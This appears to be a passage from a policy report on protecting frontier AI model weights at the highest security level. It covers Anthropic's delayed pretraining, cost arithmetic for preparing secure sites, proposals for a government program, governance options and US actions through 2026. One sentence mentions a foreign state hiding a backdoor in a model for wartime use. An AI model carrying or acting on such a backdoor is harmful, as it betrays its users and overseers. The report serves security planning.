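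### Anthropic's postponed training run

In an essay on slowing AI development published on November 30, 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

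Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. ynet says the dozens went to security work, but Mathur's fuller account, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, says they went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so the number working to prevent theft is unknown. The company plans to protect its algorithmic secrets by moving more of its research into restricted computing clusters like those it has set up for its most sensitive models.

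Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race", because the top US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but one day's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence.

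Anthropic had already mentioned in its October stock market filing that it delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect weights and other intellectual property. It warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This may be the same delay that Amodei described a month later.

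The episode shows that a leading company will accept a delay partly to protect its weights. But it's a poor guide to the cost of SL5, because six weeks isn't long enough to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip.

### Paying now to keep the choice open

Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure datacenters and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. A company that waits until it has a model worth a billion-dollar theft will be too late. IAPS adds that building in security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting them, and is sometimes the only way to get them. Gladstone AI, which warned that datacenters could become "stranded assets", wrote that if superintelligence may come soon, "we need to start building the secure facilities for it yesterday" (quoted in TIME's *Exclusive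 Report*).

But the company doesn't have to work under SL5 rules in the meantime. It can develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, which Nevo calls "optionality." Preparing this way doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

To take an example with invented numbers, a company might think there is a 25 percent chance that in two years it will have a model that needs SL5 for three years, until newer models overtake it.

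- Preparing costs $2 billion now.
- Working at SL5 costs $3 billion a year, mostly in slower research.
- If the model needs SL5 and the company isn't prepared, the expected loss from theft is $40 billion. SL5 reduces this to $8 billion.

| Strategy | Cost if the need never comes | Cost if it does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Prepare, then switch on only if needed | $2 billion | $19 billion | $6.25 billion |
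| Switch on as early as possible | $8 billion | $25 billion | $12.25 billion |

The last row assumes that the company pays for two years of SL5 before knowing whether it needs SL5. Preparing and waiting is the cheapest strategy here, and it is better than doing nothing if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 9 percent. If preparing cost $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 43 percent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the extra cost of an SL5 building, which nobody has published.

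The option is also worth less if the company uses it too late, because switching can't undo an earlier theft of the model. The task force expects the switch to take up to six months, so the company would have to begin well before it finished training the model.

### Why a company might not pay

Suppose the company bears only a quarter of the loss in this example, and its country or victims of misuse bear the rest. Doing nothing then costs the company $10 billion if the need arises. Working at SL5 costs it $9 billion plus its $2 billion share of the remaining risk, so the company would be better off doing nothing even if preparing were free. For society as a whole, preparing is still the best choice.

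Nevo gives two reasons why companies will invest too little in security. One is that some attacks wouldn't hurt a company's profits in peacetime, such as a foreign state hiding a backdoor in a model for use in wartime. The other is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

Both are arguments for public money or for rules that apply to everyone. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise calls for Washington to treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

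### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes a program lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy and other agencies. It would build secure sites in three steps:

1. Agencies study whether an SL5 datacenter is feasible, including whether they could convert an existing site.
2. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy pays for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. These would test equipment, train staff and serve government users. They could also take in a model that turned out after training to be critical to protect.
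3. The government builds full-scale sites with industry. It would own them and run them through partnerships, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

The program would also fund research on tamper-resistant AI hardware and might stockpile critical components, much as the United States stockpiles oil. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days, break-ins and deception.

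The steps are in a sensible order, because the pilots would show what SL5 costs before the government spent tens of billions. The quarterly attacks would provide a kind of evidence that companies can't buy. But intelligence agencies may not want to risk exposing their best zero-days in tests.

### Four ways to govern AI security

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, draws on interviews with experts, and compares four options for AI.

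| Option | How it works | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards mandatory for high-risk developers, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must qualify before they can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies members and can withdraw the certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
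| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and get threat intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments about programs that don't exist yet. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single option, but say that strict government rules may be justified if AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm. Only such rules have real potential to enforce protection against states.

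Authorization for federal use covers what the government buys, but the models that most need SL5 may be ones that a company uses only for its own research. A company could leave such a model poorly protected and still keep its federal contracts.

IAPS makes four more modest recommendations. It wants NIST to lead work on a datacenter standard, starting with a baseline of current best practice and later adding protection against states. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would hire two program managers to fund work on AI hardware security and physical supply chains. IAPS also wants companies and governments to share information about attacks and near misses. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it thought the attacker was acting alone. Finally, IAPS recommends shifting the supply of key components away from China.

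Except for moving supply chains, these steps would cost far less than Nevo's sites, and most would be useful even if nobody ever built one. But a standard won't shorten the time it takes to build a site, so these steps complement early construction rather than replace it.

### What the US government had done by December 2026

| Date | Action | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Section 6601 of the annual defense act tells the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states | None directly, since the duty falls on the NSA |
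| December 2025 | Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys | Binding on suppliers once the rules are in their contracts |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up government testing of advanced models before release | Voluntary |
| July 2026 | NIST publishes its draft on AI datacenter security | Advice only |

Section 6601 directly addresses the problem SL5 is meant to solve. The NSA may publish the guidance at classified or unclassified levels, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), so the public may see only part of it. The agency's AI Security Center is responsible for the work, according to Lawfare.

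Section 1513 has more force. It covers physical security as well as cybersecurity, and the Pentagon must add the rules to its purchasing regulations and its contractor certification program (Ferraro, *CMMC for AI*). The Pentagon must also weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), which could rule out something as expensive as SL5.

The June order lets companies give agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The final version says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA has taken a key role in the testing and wants access to "all" models. The order covers models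 based on their cybersecurity capabilities, and passing a test of those capabilities wouldn't show that a model's weights were secure.

Congress was considering further measures. A Senate bill published on govinfo counts theft of model weights as an incident for companies that supply frontier models under government contracts. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense act includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of enforcing federal AI safety rules, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Illinois lawmakers went further than Congress and passed a requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

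None of these measures requires a company to reach SL5, and there is no public sign that the government has begun to build or pay for an SL5 site.

### Shouldn't the lower levels come first?

Planning for SL5 may seem premature, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly haven't fully reached SL3. Criminals and disgruntled employees are a threat today, and the time security engineers spend on SL5 can't go toward fixing the weaknesses those attackers could exploit.

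It makes sense for a company to put most of its security staff on the lower levels while a small team handles the SL5 decisions about buildings and chips. SL5 includes the measures of the lower levels, and a shielded building is little use if an employee can copy the weights with a stolen password. But buildings and chips take years, while a company should be able to carry out RAND's SL3 controls in six to 12 months. If it finishes SL3 and SL4 before it talks to architects and chip makers, it adds those years to the schedule.

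### Do stolen weights lose their value too quickly?

If Chinese companies are only six to 12 months behind, and some of them publish their weights, a thief gains at most that much time. Stealing a model that has been on sale for four months would save the thief only two to eight months.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* replies that the models most worth stealing are the ones companies haven't released. These are more advanced, and a thief could use them to do AI research, generate training data or find zero-days. A stolen research model might therefore still help the thief long after it was out of date. How much it would help depends on how much AI speeds up research and whether the thief has enough chips to run the model at scale.

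The short lead is also a reason to make SL5 less burdensome. If the weights have to stay secret for one year instead of three, an enclave's limit on the rate of outgoing data can be three times as high, and researchers would have less reason to resent it.

### Can one company afford to slow down alone?

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own, because the whole industry has to. A month later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay anyway. Amodei referred to "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so even a company willing to delay will accept only so much.

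Whether slowing down makes sense depends on the competitor. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of a foreign rival and SL5 slows its research by 10 percent. Over a year, the company loses 1.2 months of its lead. A successful theft would erase the whole lead. On average, SL5 then saves more of the lead than it loses if it reduces the chance of theft that year by more than about 13 percentage points.

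The company loses the 1.2 months to an American competitor that isn't going to steal anything, with no offsetting gain. The objection is therefore strong against one company switching on SL5 by itself, unless that company cares more about the foreign rival than the domestic one. It is much weaker against a rule for all leading companies, and against preparing for SL5, which costs money but takes hardly any research time.

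### Secrecy, power and outside scrutiny

SL5 would keep the most capable models in facilities that few people may enter. If the government also owned the buildings and vetted the staff, it would gain great influence over who can use those models. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks that states will inevitably take more control of AI for security reasons and that the risks are real. But Leicht warns of "dangerous and self-entrenching power concentration" and wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

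Scrutiny of AI companies and their models is already suffering. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration's framework for AI models was still unpublished in October 2026, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let in outside evaluators but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

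Arnold has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy but still favors military-grade protection for the most dangerous models. The two positions are compatible if the secrecy covers only what a thief could use. Evaluators can query a model through the same narrow interface that researchers use, which doesn't let them copy it. A company can publish test results, accidents and the names of its government customers without weakening an enclave's security.

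Research know-how is the harder case, because evaluators may need to understand how a company trained a model to judge it. This objection gets stronger as SL5 expands from protecting weights to protecting ideas. A government that pays for SL5 sites could make public reporting and independent evaluation conditions of the funding from the start, while it still has something to offer in return.

### Would anyone adopt the real thing?

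Some evidence supports the former security specialist's prediction that companies would refuse strict isolation and settle for a poor substitute. When Nevo wrote the proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

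Anthropic's restricted clusters suggest that companies will accept some isolation when they think a model is valuable enough. A partial version of SL5 would also stop many attackers less capable than a top-priority state operation, so it could be worth the cost.

Falsely labeling a datacenter SL5 would do more harm than the missing security measures themselves. A company that believed it had reached SL5 might train a model it would otherwise have postponed, and a government might allow it. The draft standard makes mislabeling easier by letting companies approve their own Red Zones. A government should therefore have its own testers attack the site before it relies on a company's claim to have reached SL5.
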